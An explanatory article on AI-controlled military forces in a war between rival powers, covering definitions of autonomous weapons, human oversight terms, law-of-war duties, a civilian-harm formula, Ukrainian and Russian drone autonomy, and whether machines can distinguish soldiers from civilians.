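# AI-Controlled Forces in a War Between Rival Powers: Civilian Casualties, Human Soldiers and Human Oversight

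## What is an AI-controlled force, and how is harm to civilians counted?

An AI-controlled force is a military unit of uncrewed machines, such as drones, ground vehicles or boats, in which people set the task and software directs most of the movement, target selection and firing. No two states of similar strength have yet fought a war mainly with such forces, so predictions about one must rely on indirect evidence from the war in Ukraine, AI-assisted targeting in other wars, experiments on how people supervise machines, models of conflict, and the law of war. Supporters of automation expect fewer people to die because machines will replace soldiers and hit what they aim at. Opponents expect more attacks under weaker control. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the same word for different machines or count different kinds of harm.

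### Autonomous weapons and their neighbours

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how such a weapon works. After a person switches it on, its sensors measure signals such as heat, shape, speed, sound or radio emissions. Software compares the readings with a target profile, which is a stored description of a kind of target, such as the outline and infrared signature of a type of tank. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who switched it on does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. In effect, the passing vehicle or person triggers the strike, as the ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains.

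This definition does not require artificial intelligence. A landmine meets it in a crude way, and so do the automatic guns that warships have long used against incoming missiles. The definition depends on whether a person or the machine picks the target, so even a very advanced machine does not meet it if a person picks the targets.

A remotely piloted drone is uncrewed but not autonomous, because a pilot watches through its camera, chooses what to hit and gives the command. The same is true of a drone with last-stage guidance, where the pilot picks a particular tank and software keeps the drone on it for the final part of the flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone. Operators flew them by hand until the final dive, and the software could keep chasing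 the chosen target if the data link failed. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such "locking on", as well as decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets but leave a person to order the attack.

These distinctions are hard to apply in practice. The Pentagon's directive counts a weapon as only semi-autonomous if it attacks individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may now search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The case looks easier under the Red Cross definition, because a swarm that hunts for anything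 shaped like a tank is selecting its own targets, whatever the operator had in mind at launch. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) found that the official definitions of states and international bodies stress different features of these weapons, which leads their users to different legal and ethical conclusions.

### In, on and out of the loop

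Much of the debate uses other terms, which describe the person's role. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the standard wording to a 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", it selects and attacks targets without any human input. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous class roughly matches "in the loop", and its "operator-supervised" class is closest to "on the loop".

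The terms are useful shorthand, but they are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India also points out. No treaty defines them, and a conference of states in Geneva in November 2026 led to two more years of talks, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

DiNapoli, a lawyer in the United States Army, wants the Pentagon to stop using the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". His first objection is that the right term depends on what the loop includes. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a distance from the car ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop is the whole task of driving, but on it, watching, if the loop is only the control of speed and distance. The same problem arises with a pilot who directs a group of uncrewed aircraft by "calling plays", as a former Air Force secretary described the plan.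 One might call that pilot in the loop or on it, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, has classed a person who gives only the initial order as out of it.

DiNapoli's other main complaint, that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person must do, seems more serious for civilians. An officer who studies a target for an hour and an officer who taps "approve" after two seconds are both in the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a British text on military AI, adds that the amount of human involvement can change during an operation. A drone might need a pilot's approval while its radio works and attack on its own once the radio fails. The terms therefore have a definite meaning only when they describe a specific decision at a specific moment, including who can approve or stop the strike and how much time and information they have.

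### What a peer war changes

A peer war is a high-intensity war between states with comparable forces, in which neither side controls the air or the radio spectrum. Most of what the public knows about military drones comes instead from the counter-insurgency campaigns in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy could seldom shoot down American drones or cut their communication links, and a crew could watch one house for hours before anyone decided to fire.

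A peer enemy jams radio and satellite-navigation signals, so a pilot may lose the video feed just as the drone nears its target. Onboard cameras and software can then finish the flight. Outlook India points out that resistance to jamming does not by itself make a weapon autonomous, because a drone can find its own way and still need a person's approval to attack. But giving approval during the flight requires a working link. Without one, approval has to come beforehand or not at all, which is the main military reason for autonomy. A peer enemy can also feed false signals to sensors or break into software, which is partly why the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

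Each side also shoots down aircraft that circle slowly over a target, which leaves the attacker less time to notice that a family lives next door. Two industrial states can build attack drones in very large quantities, and no army has enough staff to study every target as closely as a team of analysts once studied a single house. Finally, each side can strike the other's factories, ports, power stations and cities, whereas insurgents could rarely strike the home territory of the power they fought.

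War between peers may favour civilians in one respect. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they are unlawful, observes that such wars often depend on wearing down the enemy's equipment. Picking a lawful target is then largely a matter of recognising objects such as tanks, jets, ammunition depots and bunkers, which is much easier than identifying insurgents who dress like everybody else. The ICRC accepts part of this, and says that weapons triggered by tanks, radars or warships carry a lower risk of hitting something civilian. But the argument applies only to such equipment. Armies also sleep in hotels, cross bridges and borrow lorries, and whether those are lawful targets depends on who is using them that day.

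### The legal duties

International humanitarian law, the law of war, applies to every weapon, including autonomous ones. Much of the wording below comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A machine can carry out technical tasks, but commanders and soldiers have the legal duties and are responsible for whether an attack is lawful.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. If an army takes over a civilian lorry to carry troops to the front, the enemy may destroy it on that journey, but not once it has gone back to delivering vegetables.

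Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a proper military target is still illegal if the expected harm to civilians is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule sets no numerical limit. An army could probably justify destroying a large ammunition depot even if it expected to kill a watchman who lived beside it, but it could hardly justify bringing down a full apartment block to kill one sniper.

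Attackers must also do everything feasible to check the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances allow, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Suppose a commander could achieve the same military aim with a weapon that nobody can stop after launch or with one that an operator can turn away if a bus drives up. In the ICRC's view, the law may then require the commander to use the second weapon.

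The last duty protects fighters who are out of combat because they have surrendered, been captured or been disabled by wounds. A soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands is no longer a lawful target, but a wounded soldier can still be lawfully attacked if he keeps shooting.

People have to make these judgements earlier when they use autonomous weapons. The user does not pick the particular target, so the ICRC holds that the user must assess every possible strike when switching the weapon on, across the whole area and period in which it is active. A commander can do that for a weapon that runs for ten minutes over open sea, but it is hard to see how anybody could do it for one that roams a city for a day.

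### How to count harm to civilians

Obeying all these rules does not bring civilian deaths to zero. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* stresses, an army may lawfully carry out an attack that it knows will harm civilians, provided that the target is military and the army keeps the harm as low as it feasibly can and in proportion. A count of civilian harm therefore has to include the victims of lawful attacks along with those of errors and crimes. One way to set it out is

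$$H = N \times h + D + I$$

where $H$ is total civilian harm, $N$ is the number of attacks on what the attacker takes to be military targets, and $h$ is the expected number of civilian casualties (killed or injured) per attack. $D$ stands for casualties from deliberate attacks on civilians, and $I$ for indirect harm: the people who die or fall ill because the war has taken away their power, water, medical care or homes.

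If software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the passengers count under $N \times h$, as do bystanders near a real troop carrier, because nobody meant to attack civilians. If a drone pilot chases a cyclist he knows to be a civilian, the cyclist counts under $D$. When a missile hits a power station that supplies an arms factory, the dead engineers count under $N \times h$ and the hospital patients whose machines stop count under $I$. Counting attacks requires a convention, because lawyers disagree on whether an autonomous weapon that strikes several times has made one attack or several. The ICRC treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a person or object as a separate attack. By that count, a drone that destroys three lorries one after another adds three to $N$.

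Much of the argument about automation concerns only $h$, which is not enough to calculate the toll. The figures in this table are invented, and $D$ and $I$ are set to zero.

| Invented case | Attacks ($N$) | Civilian casualties per attack ($h$) | Civilian casualties |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older force | 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Automated force, twice as many attacks | 2,000 | 0.04 | 80 |
| Automated force, four times as many attacks | 4,000 | 0.04 | 160 |

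An automated attack harms 60 per cent fewer civilians on average than an attack by the older force. Civilian casualties still fall if the army attacks twice as often, but rise by 60 if it attacks four times as often. Better accuracy therefore lowers the total only if the number of attacks grows by less than a factor of 2.5, the ratio of the two harm rates (0.10 divided by 0.04).

Real wars would be more complicated than the table, because $h$ may change as $N$ rises. An army's first thousand targets may be tanks in fields, and its next three thousand vans in towns. But $N$ could fall if accurate weapons end a war early.

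Better sensors do not reduce $D$ when the attacker wants to hit an ambulance, and they may help him find it. $I$ depends heavily on what an army chooses to destroy, and an accurate strike on a transformer can leave a whole district without heating. The legal rule of proportionality requires attackers to weigh indirect or "reverberating" harm that they could reasonably have foreseen, and the ICRC sets no limit of time or distance on that duty. But they weigh it before each attack, based on what they expect at the time. Several states prefer to judge the military advantage of linked strikes as a whole, but even then the attack must be a finite event. Proportionality therefore doesn't limit the total toll of a war, and each of the 4,000 attacks in the table might pass the legal test.

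For civilians, the question is whether $N$, $h$, $D$ and $I$ would each rise or fall if machines did most of the fighting. For soldiers, it is what work they would still do and how many would die doing it. For oversight, it is whether people could follow such a force closely enough, at the speed it fights, to stop an attack that should not happen.

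## How much fighting do machines already do on their own?

Software already flies many attack drones the last few hundred metres to their targets, and it can guide some of them over long distances without satellite signals. People still choose most targets and do most of the planning. Nearly all the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, where jamming has given both sides a strong reason to automate. The table shows the situation in late 2026.

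| Function | What the software does | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | Works out the drone's position from camera images | Routine on some longer-range drones |
| Target recognition | Labels objects in the picture | Routine as an aid to people |
| Last-stage guidance | Steers onto a target that a pilot has chosen | Routine |
| Choice of target | Finds a target and attacks it without approval | Likely in Russian combat use; claimed for Ukraine |
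| Coordination of groups | Divides the work among several machines | On trial |
| Planning | Decides what to attack, when and with what | Mostly human work, with software analysing the data |

### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

The pilot of a short-range drone needs one radio link to send commands and another to receive video from its camera. A jammer broadcasts stronger noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses the picture, the controls or both. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from an American research institute, describes two Russian methods. Large transmitters disrupt signals over wide areas, while portable ones protect a single valuable object out to 200 or 300 metres, cutting the link in the final seconds of a drone's approach.

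Ukrainian drones can also lose their links when hills or buildings block radio waves, or when Ukraine's own jammers interfere. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that the Hornet, a medium-range drone that its crew controls through a Starlink satellite terminal, can lose its connection in a steep dive.

A drone that loses its link to the pilot can crash, hold its course in case the link returns, or finish the attack on its own. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a "cruise control" that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the jammed area. This doesn't help if the target is inside that area. A fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind the drone avoids the jamming but limits the drone's range. Otherwise the pilot has to choose the target before the drone enters the jammed area and let software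 fly the rest of the way. If the jamming starts 300 metres from the target and the software can take over at 500, the pilot has 200 metres in which to hand over control. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about seven seconds.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack of this kind near Borysivka, a Russian-held village by the border. A Ukrainian reconnaissance drone had seen signs that a Russian drone crew was moving into abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but both lost their links and fell. A third crew then flew a Bumblebee, a quadcopter with last-stage guidance. The navigator confirmed the building by comparing the video with a digital map, and the pilot flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its connection near the ground but kept the warehouse in view and exploded against the outer wall. It was unclear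 whether any Russian soldiers were hurt.

### From camera image to impact

A drone that cannot receive satellite signals can find its way by looking at the ground. Before launch, its crew loads a route and a set of satellite images. In flight, the onboard computer looks for landmarks in the camera picture, such as a road junction or the edge of a wood, and searches for the part of the stored map that resembles the picture most. In symbols, it estimates the drone's position as

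$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x S(I, M_x)$$

where $I$ is the camera image, $M_x$ is the piece of the map that the camera ought to see from position $x$, and $S$ is a score for how alike the two are. The computer then steers towards the next point on the route. CSIS found that Ukrainian long-range drones usually follow more than 1,000 such points to get round Russian air defences.

Between matches with the map, the computer can estimate the drone's movement from how far objects on the ground shift from one frame to the next, a method called visual odometry. Small errors add up until a new match corrects them. With an error of 2 per cent, the drone's estimated position would be off by 200 metres after ten kilometres without a match. Snow, smoke or a featureless field makes a good match harder to find.

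Near the target, the computer runs a different program, a neural network that developers have trained on thousands of labelled pictures of tanks, guns, lorries and people. It draws boxes around objects in each frame and gives each box a score for every class, say 0.85 for "tank" and 0.10 for "lorry". The developers set a threshold above which a score counts as a detection. With a lower threshold, the network finds more of the tanks but also labels more tractors as tanks.

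Targets are harder to recognise at a distance. If a simple camera records 640 pixels across a 60-degree view, a tank seven metres long covers about 13 of those pixels at 300 metres and only four at a kilometre. That gives the network very little detail to work with unless the camera is sharper or has a zoom. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers have nevertheless raised the usual recognition range in combat from 300 metres to about one kilometre.

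The network can recognise only the classes of object it was trained on. ZIR, a Ukrainian module, recognises infantry, artillery and tanks, as well as minivans and civilian cars. It classifies a vehicle by its appearance and cannot tell who is inside. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says that the computer compares the camera image with stored examples but does not understand the situation as an operator does.

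The last step is locking onto the target. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose software flies the final 500 metres. A pilot steered the drone by hand and selected an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. CSIS explains that one algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another controls the flight. Locking on also helps where nobody is jamming, because video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and in that time a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

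Last-stage guidance was rare in 2024, when Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of the nearly two million it built, or about 0.5 per cent. According to the website Trench Art, large-scale use began on short-range drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing medium-range drones in 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision in combat use, and the ministry wants to put the technology on every drone at the front. This count does not show how many strikes depend on those systems. In January 2026 VTC News reported that drones under full human control were still numerous and caused most of the casualties.

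### Does guidance software raise hit rates to 80 per cent?

Hunder (2024), in *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems*, cited an unnamed Ukrainian official who predicted that AI-operated drones could reach a hit rate of about 80 per cent. The official put the existing rate at 30 to 50 per cent for most units and only 10 per cent for some new pilots. The common claim that guidance software has already raised the hit rate of short-range drones from 30–50 per cent to about 80 per cent goes back at least to this Reuters report, where the higher figure was a forecast. Another edition of the story, Reuters' *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, had a subheading that credited "early tests" with the improvement, but Hunder's article describes no such tests.

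CSIS gives an even larger rise, from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Its evidence is that several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. They had relevant experience, but companies that make guidance software have a reason to favour high numbers. CSIS does not report a trial comparing similar missions with and without the software. Its baseline also varies, from 10–15 per cent for most missions to 30–50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* later called the effect measurable, but took its numbers from CSIS.

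CSIS adds that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine. This follows from the hit rates, so it is not separate evidence. If each drone hits with probability $p$, an attacker needs an average of $1/p$ drones per hit, or about eight at 12 per cent and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

The hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. Suppose 100 take off, 50 get close enough to lock on, and 40 of those hit. The hit rate is 80 per cent per lock but only 40 per cent per launch. The meaning of a "hit" is loose too, since Ukrainian operators expect the software to bring a drone within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may not be close enough to disable a tank. Jamming often hides the result as well. A manager at NORDA Dynamics, which had delivered more than 10,000 guidance units, told Hunder that they had "definitely" destroyed three tanks and made many strikes on supply targets,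 but he could not confirm every strike.

The software very probably helps, because a drone that would have crashed now has a chance of reaching its target. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot who says he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without it. But nobody has published a measurement that would support 80 per cent as a general figure, and any such figure would quickly go out of date as the enemy adapts. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones reaching their targets was constantly falling. A hit rate is also a limited guide to civilian harm, because it measures whether the drone reached the object the pilot chose, and the pilot may have chosen wrongly.

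### Who chooses the target?

Ukraine's defence ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on whom or what to attack. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat experience for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider in August 2026 that all systems now on the battlefield keep a person in the loop "to a significant extent", according to UNIAN.

An expert told UNN in September 2026 that AI selects and recognises targets in almost every long-range strike on Russian supply lines that Ukrainian drone units show publicly. He may be right, but a video of a drone diving at a lorry doesn't show whether a person or software chose the lorry. UNN also describes an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for a target by itself. If the drone then attacks without further approval, it is an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition.

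Ukraine has made a similar claim about Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases with drones smuggled close by in lorries. It says that some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and that their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. Planners had chosen the airbases beforehand, so the drones had a much narrower task than searching a battlefield.

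The most explicit claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who described to *New Scientist* a 2024 test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar that became public in June 2026. Ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", according to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026). In that mode they searched for targets and attacked whatever they found. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that they had no video feed or any other link, so nobody could watch the attack or stop it. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) gives the result as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

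This account comes from the man who made the drones. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it, and officially the country does not field weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out. The later inspection also leaves doubt, because a camera can show two bodies and a wrecked lorry but, on a front full of artillery and piloted drones, may not show which weapon hit them. If the account is accurate, ten drones made at most three successful attacks. That would be no better than many human pilots manage, though nobody has said how many targets were in the area. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test.

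The evidence about Russia's V2U drone is stronger, because Ukrainian specialists have examined the machines. They found a computer able to run recognition software, but no components that would let an operator control the drone. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) combines these findings with the drones' behaviour in battle and concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. She adds that Russia has kept using and changing the drone despite civilian casualties.

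The word "likely" is justified because a missing radio proves only that nobody could steer or recall the drone after launch, and a cruise missile with fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio either. Showing that the V2U selects its own targets also requires evidence of what its software does or how it behaved, and outsiders can check a circuit board more easily than a report of behaviour. Still, Digi24's *Dronele care vânează soldați* reports a similar finding. Serhii Beskrestnov, a consultant to Ukraine's forces, examined a captured Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals and said that it could find and attack targets on its own.

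Such software could spread quickly if Russia judges it a success. Bondar describes how civilian engineers and volunteers started the Molniya, a simple Russian drone, and how the state paid for standardisation and mass production only once it had worked in battle. With small changes to the airframe and a software update, the same design can attack, conduct reconnaissance or carry supplies.

The decision to attack may be easiest to automate further in interceptors, the drones that destroy other drones. The sky has fewer objects in it than a village street, and an incoming attack drone has nobody aboard. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). An operator could approve each interception in a small raid, but might have to approve one every few seconds in a raid of several dozen drones.

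Developers have sometimes been too optimistic about how soon drones would operate on their own. In October 2025 Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, described a drone that would find its target, drop explosives, assess the damage and fly home after a soldier pressed one button. He thought thousands might exist by the end of 2026. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said at the time that no complete system of this kind existed yet, though some devices had parts of it. When NPR visited the company a year later, the pilot still picked the target, and Azhnyuk said drones might designate their own targets "some years in the future".

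### The United States and China

American policy leaves more room for autonomous weapons than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Small Wars Journal notes that it remains unclear what level is appropriate when radio signals are heavily jammed. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, plans to automate more of the sensing and coordination while a person keeps the final decision to use force.

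Some American companies' drones have faced severe jamming in Ukraine. Skydio had designed its X2 reconnaissance drone to Pentagon requirements from the early 2010s, with Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated it in 2022. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a successor that can resist jamming and navigate without satellites. Shield AI flew its V-BAT drone against seven powerful jammers in a 2024 trial. On a later flight, it flew about 95 kilometres into contested territory and sent back the position of a Russian air-defence battery, which Ukrainian forces then destroyed with rockets. Both cases concern navigation and reconnaissance, so they do not show that American software can choose targets reliably.

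China has fought no major war since 1979, so its uncrewed forces have no combat record comparable with Ukraine's or Russia's. China still affects both countries' programmes. It has banned the sale of key drone and electronic parts to Ukraine, and Russian developers adapt Chinese AI models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Small Wars Journal lists China, the United States and Russia among the powers that tend to resist new binding rules on autonomous weapons because they want to stay flexible and keep a military edge.

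### What a fully automated force still lacks

An automated force would need machines that cooperate when they cannot talk to each other. Suppose that ten drones attack ten lorries, and each drone picks a lorry at random. On average they will attack only about 6.5 different lorries, because

$$10\left(1 - 0.9^{10}\right) \approx 6.5$$

The other drones will follow one another onto lorries that another drone has already targeted. They could avoid this by sharing their choice of targets over the radio, but a peer enemy will jam it. V2U drones appear to use visual markings to fly as a group, which partly solves the problem. A marking can help one drone follow another, but it can hardly convey a changing list of which drone attacks which target. In 2025 CSIS found only small experiments with Ukrainian swarms (groups of drones that communicate and adjust their actions together).

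Planning is further from automation than flying. AI already helps to analyse more than 50,000 video feeds that Ukraine's army receives from the front each month. The defence ministry says its Avengers software detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in video, at 2.2 seconds per item, but gives no rate of false alarms. Once equipment has been located, somebody still has to decide which of it is worth attacking and what the attack should achieve. An operator of the Lyutyi, a long-range drone, told CSIS that he usually gets a minute-by-minute mission plan of 15 to 20 pages, which analysts and intelligence officers help to prepare. In March 2026 the ministry opened a centre to spread AI across the armed forces, and military units are testing some of its first products.

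Drones also require physical work. Azhnyuk told Kakissis (2026), in *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield*, that Ukraine would build over seven million short-range drones in 2026, or more than 19,000 a day. People have to carry them to the front, charge them, attach the explosives and repair the ones that come back. Engineers need several weeks to a month to adjust the ZIR module to a new type of drone, and they must keep retraining the recognition software as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030 across civilian and military work, so its planners evidently don't expect autonomy to eliminate the need for staff.

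Ground combat is even harder to automate. A flying drone meets few obstacles, but a ground robot has to cross mud, ditches, rubble and fallen branches, any of which can also hide a person. Ukraine has taken Russian positions with ground robots and drones alone, but CSIS reports that operators steered the robots remotely in the first such attack, in December 2024. CSIS also found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to automate the robots' navigation. DevDroid makes machine guns that detect and track people automatically. It could also let them fire automatically, but is waiting until it has more experience and feedback from ground troops. One of its worries is that Russian and Ukrainian soldiers sometimes wear the same uniform.

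## Can a machine tell a soldier from a civilian?

Recognition software can often detect whether a person is wearing a uniform or holding something shaped like a rifle. It is harder to determine whether that person is a lawful target, which also depends on what they are doing and whether they can still fight. The software could misclassify a uniformed medic or prisoner as a lawful target, or overlook a man in jeans who is directing mortar fire by phone. How often misidentification kills civilians depends on both the software and where an army uses it.

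### Why a machine might do better than a soldier

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for using robots in papers from 2007 onwards. He argued that they might one day obey the law of war more reliably than human soldiers do, though not perfectly. A soldier who sees a stranger reach into his coat has to guess whether he is reaching for a grenade, because waiting to find out could get the soldier killed. A robot can wait, because no soldier dies if it is destroyed. It also feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin added that people under stress interpret what they see to fit what they expect, so a ship's crew expecting an air attack may mistake an airliner for a fighter.

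He also designed a safeguard he called an ethical governor. Before the robot fires, a separate program compares the proposed shot with a set of rules drawn from the law of war and the mission's orders. It blocks the shot if any rule forbids it or if no order calls for it. But the governor depends on the recognition software for its facts. If that software has labelled a farmer as an infantryman, the governor will apply the rules for infantrymen to him.

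Other supporters compare the machine with older weapons rather than with soldiers. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that some experts want AI to be compulsory in future weapons because artillery shells and unguided bombs fall without any check on what is below. Deptula, in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons*, argues that autonomous weapons, used by experienced operators who know the law, could advance the aims of those who want to ban them.

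The patience Arkin describes is more useful in some machines than in others. An armed ground robot guarding a road can stand still for an hour while a stranger decides whether to put down a bag. A short-range drone has a small battery and may approach at 100 kilometres an hour, so it has seconds to observe a person before it strikes or flies past. Somebody also has to decide how long the robot waits. If robots set to hold their fire until identification is 99 per cent certain keep getting destroyed, a commander who is short of robots has a reason to lower the threshold to 90 per cent.

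A machine without fear or anger also lacks pity. Markus Reisner, an Austrian colonel quoted in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, points out that a drone pilot may hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, even from far away. He doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. The law doesn't require mercy towards a soldier who is still fighting, so a machine could obey every rule and still kill people whom a human pilot would have spared. Arkin himself has supported a moratorium on these weapons until they can meet the standard he set.

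### Does the law demand a weapon that can tell the difference?

Human Rights Watch and several scholars argue that autonomous weapons break the rule of distinction because they cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants. Nathan Wood, a researcher on the ethics of war who wrote *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the critics demand more than the rule requires, because it binds the people who attack. A rifle cannot tell a civilian from a combatant either, but it is lawful because a soldier can aim it at a military target. Wood therefore thinks a commander has to ask what a particular autonomous weapon does badly and whether that matters where he wants to use it. Some anti-tank weapons find their targets by sound or ground vibrations, and may strike a bulldozer or a tractor by mistake. A commander could send one against an armoured column on an empty plain, but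 would need a much stronger reason to send it over farmland at harvest time.

Wood tests his view on an invented case. An enemy command centre in a city holds mostly soldiers, along with five to ten civilians such as cleaners and secretaries. Destroying it is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker could drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in a small armed quadcopter that recognises uniforms very reliably and weapons less so. The quadcopter would probably shoot three to five of the civilians, because its software confuses mops with rifles and telephone receivers with pistols.

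Many people would feel that the quadcopter is worse in one respect, because it picks out a cleaner and shoots her, while the bomb kills her as a bystander. Wood answers that the attacker has directed both weapons at the command centre and that neither weapon has intentions of its own, so the law obliges the attacker to use the one he expects to kill fewer civilians. Some scholars disagree, arguing that even the bomb would violate distinction, because the attacker knows he cannot destroy the building without killing the civilians in it.

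Wood's conclusion seems right if one accepts his premises, but they are demanding. The attacker can expect "three to five" deaths only if somebody has tested the quadcopter in buildings like this one, among people who carry mops and telephones. The comparison also changes if the attacker has a third choice, such as attacking at night when the cleaners have gone home. The quadcopter does well partly because nearly everybody in the building is a soldier. In the office block next door, the same software would encounter a few dozen workers with telephones and hardly any lawful targets.

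Wood's case is strongest for weapons that attack equipment. Military jets fly far faster than airliners, an incoming missile is always hostile, and nobody could reasonably mistake a civilian ship for a destroyer. A radar-homing weapon needs to recognise only a type of radio signal, although it may also home in on a civilian radar station. A tank remains a military objective whether it is moving, parked or under repair, so recognising it is most of what it takes to decide whether it is a lawful target. The crew may be trying to surrender, but that is rare enough to treat as an exception.

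Cars and lorries are harder to classify, because both armies in Ukraine use civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and even make assaults. People are the hardest, because a person can go from being a lawful target to being protected within a minute, without any change in clothes, face or build.

### Surrender, wounds and disguise

Wood points out that the law would require a robot to recognise a soldier's signal of surrender, but not to understand his intentions. Some critics say a robot could never respect surrender because it would need that understanding. The law, however, protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", which he can do visibly or audibly by putting down his weapon and raising his hands, holding up a white flag, or shouting.

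Wood also claims that machines can already recognise such gestures reliably, but his evidence is thin. He cites two articles from 2015 about South Korean sentry guns that could supposedly shout warnings and recognise several signs of surrender. Even if the guns could do this, a gun covering one fixed strip of ground has an easier task than a drone that encounters people from every angle, in smoke, among trees and at speed.

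A cheap drone may have little visual detail, and little time, to tell a soldier from a civilian. A simple camera that records a tank as 13 pixels wide at 300 metres would record a standing man at that range as about three pixels tall and one wide. At 50 metres he would be about 20 pixels tall, and his raised hand would cover roughly one pixel. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 50 metres in 1.8 seconds. A sharper camera or the ability to hover would help, but either would add to the cost of a weapon that armies buy by the million.

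Wounded soldiers are harder to recognise than surrendering ones, since an unconscious man makes no signal. The law protects people whom the attacker "should" recognise as incapable of defending themselves, and courts judge a soldier's decision by the information he could reasonably have had at the time. Wood infers that the duty varies with what the attacker can perceive. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear a wounded man scream and must take account of it, while the pilot of a fast jet often cannot know that someone is wounded. The standard for an autonomous weapon would depend on its sensors and its distance from the target.

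This could give armies a perverse reason to buy drones with poor sensors, but they are limited by another rule, which forbids attackers to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. Wood therefore accepts that an autonomous weapon must have at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of combat, or that commanders must use it in a way that prevents the problem, for instance in a single strike with no second pass over the wounded. A drone that circles above a battlefield and attacks repeatedly would have to tell a dying man from one who is lying down to take aim or keeping still because he has heard the drone.

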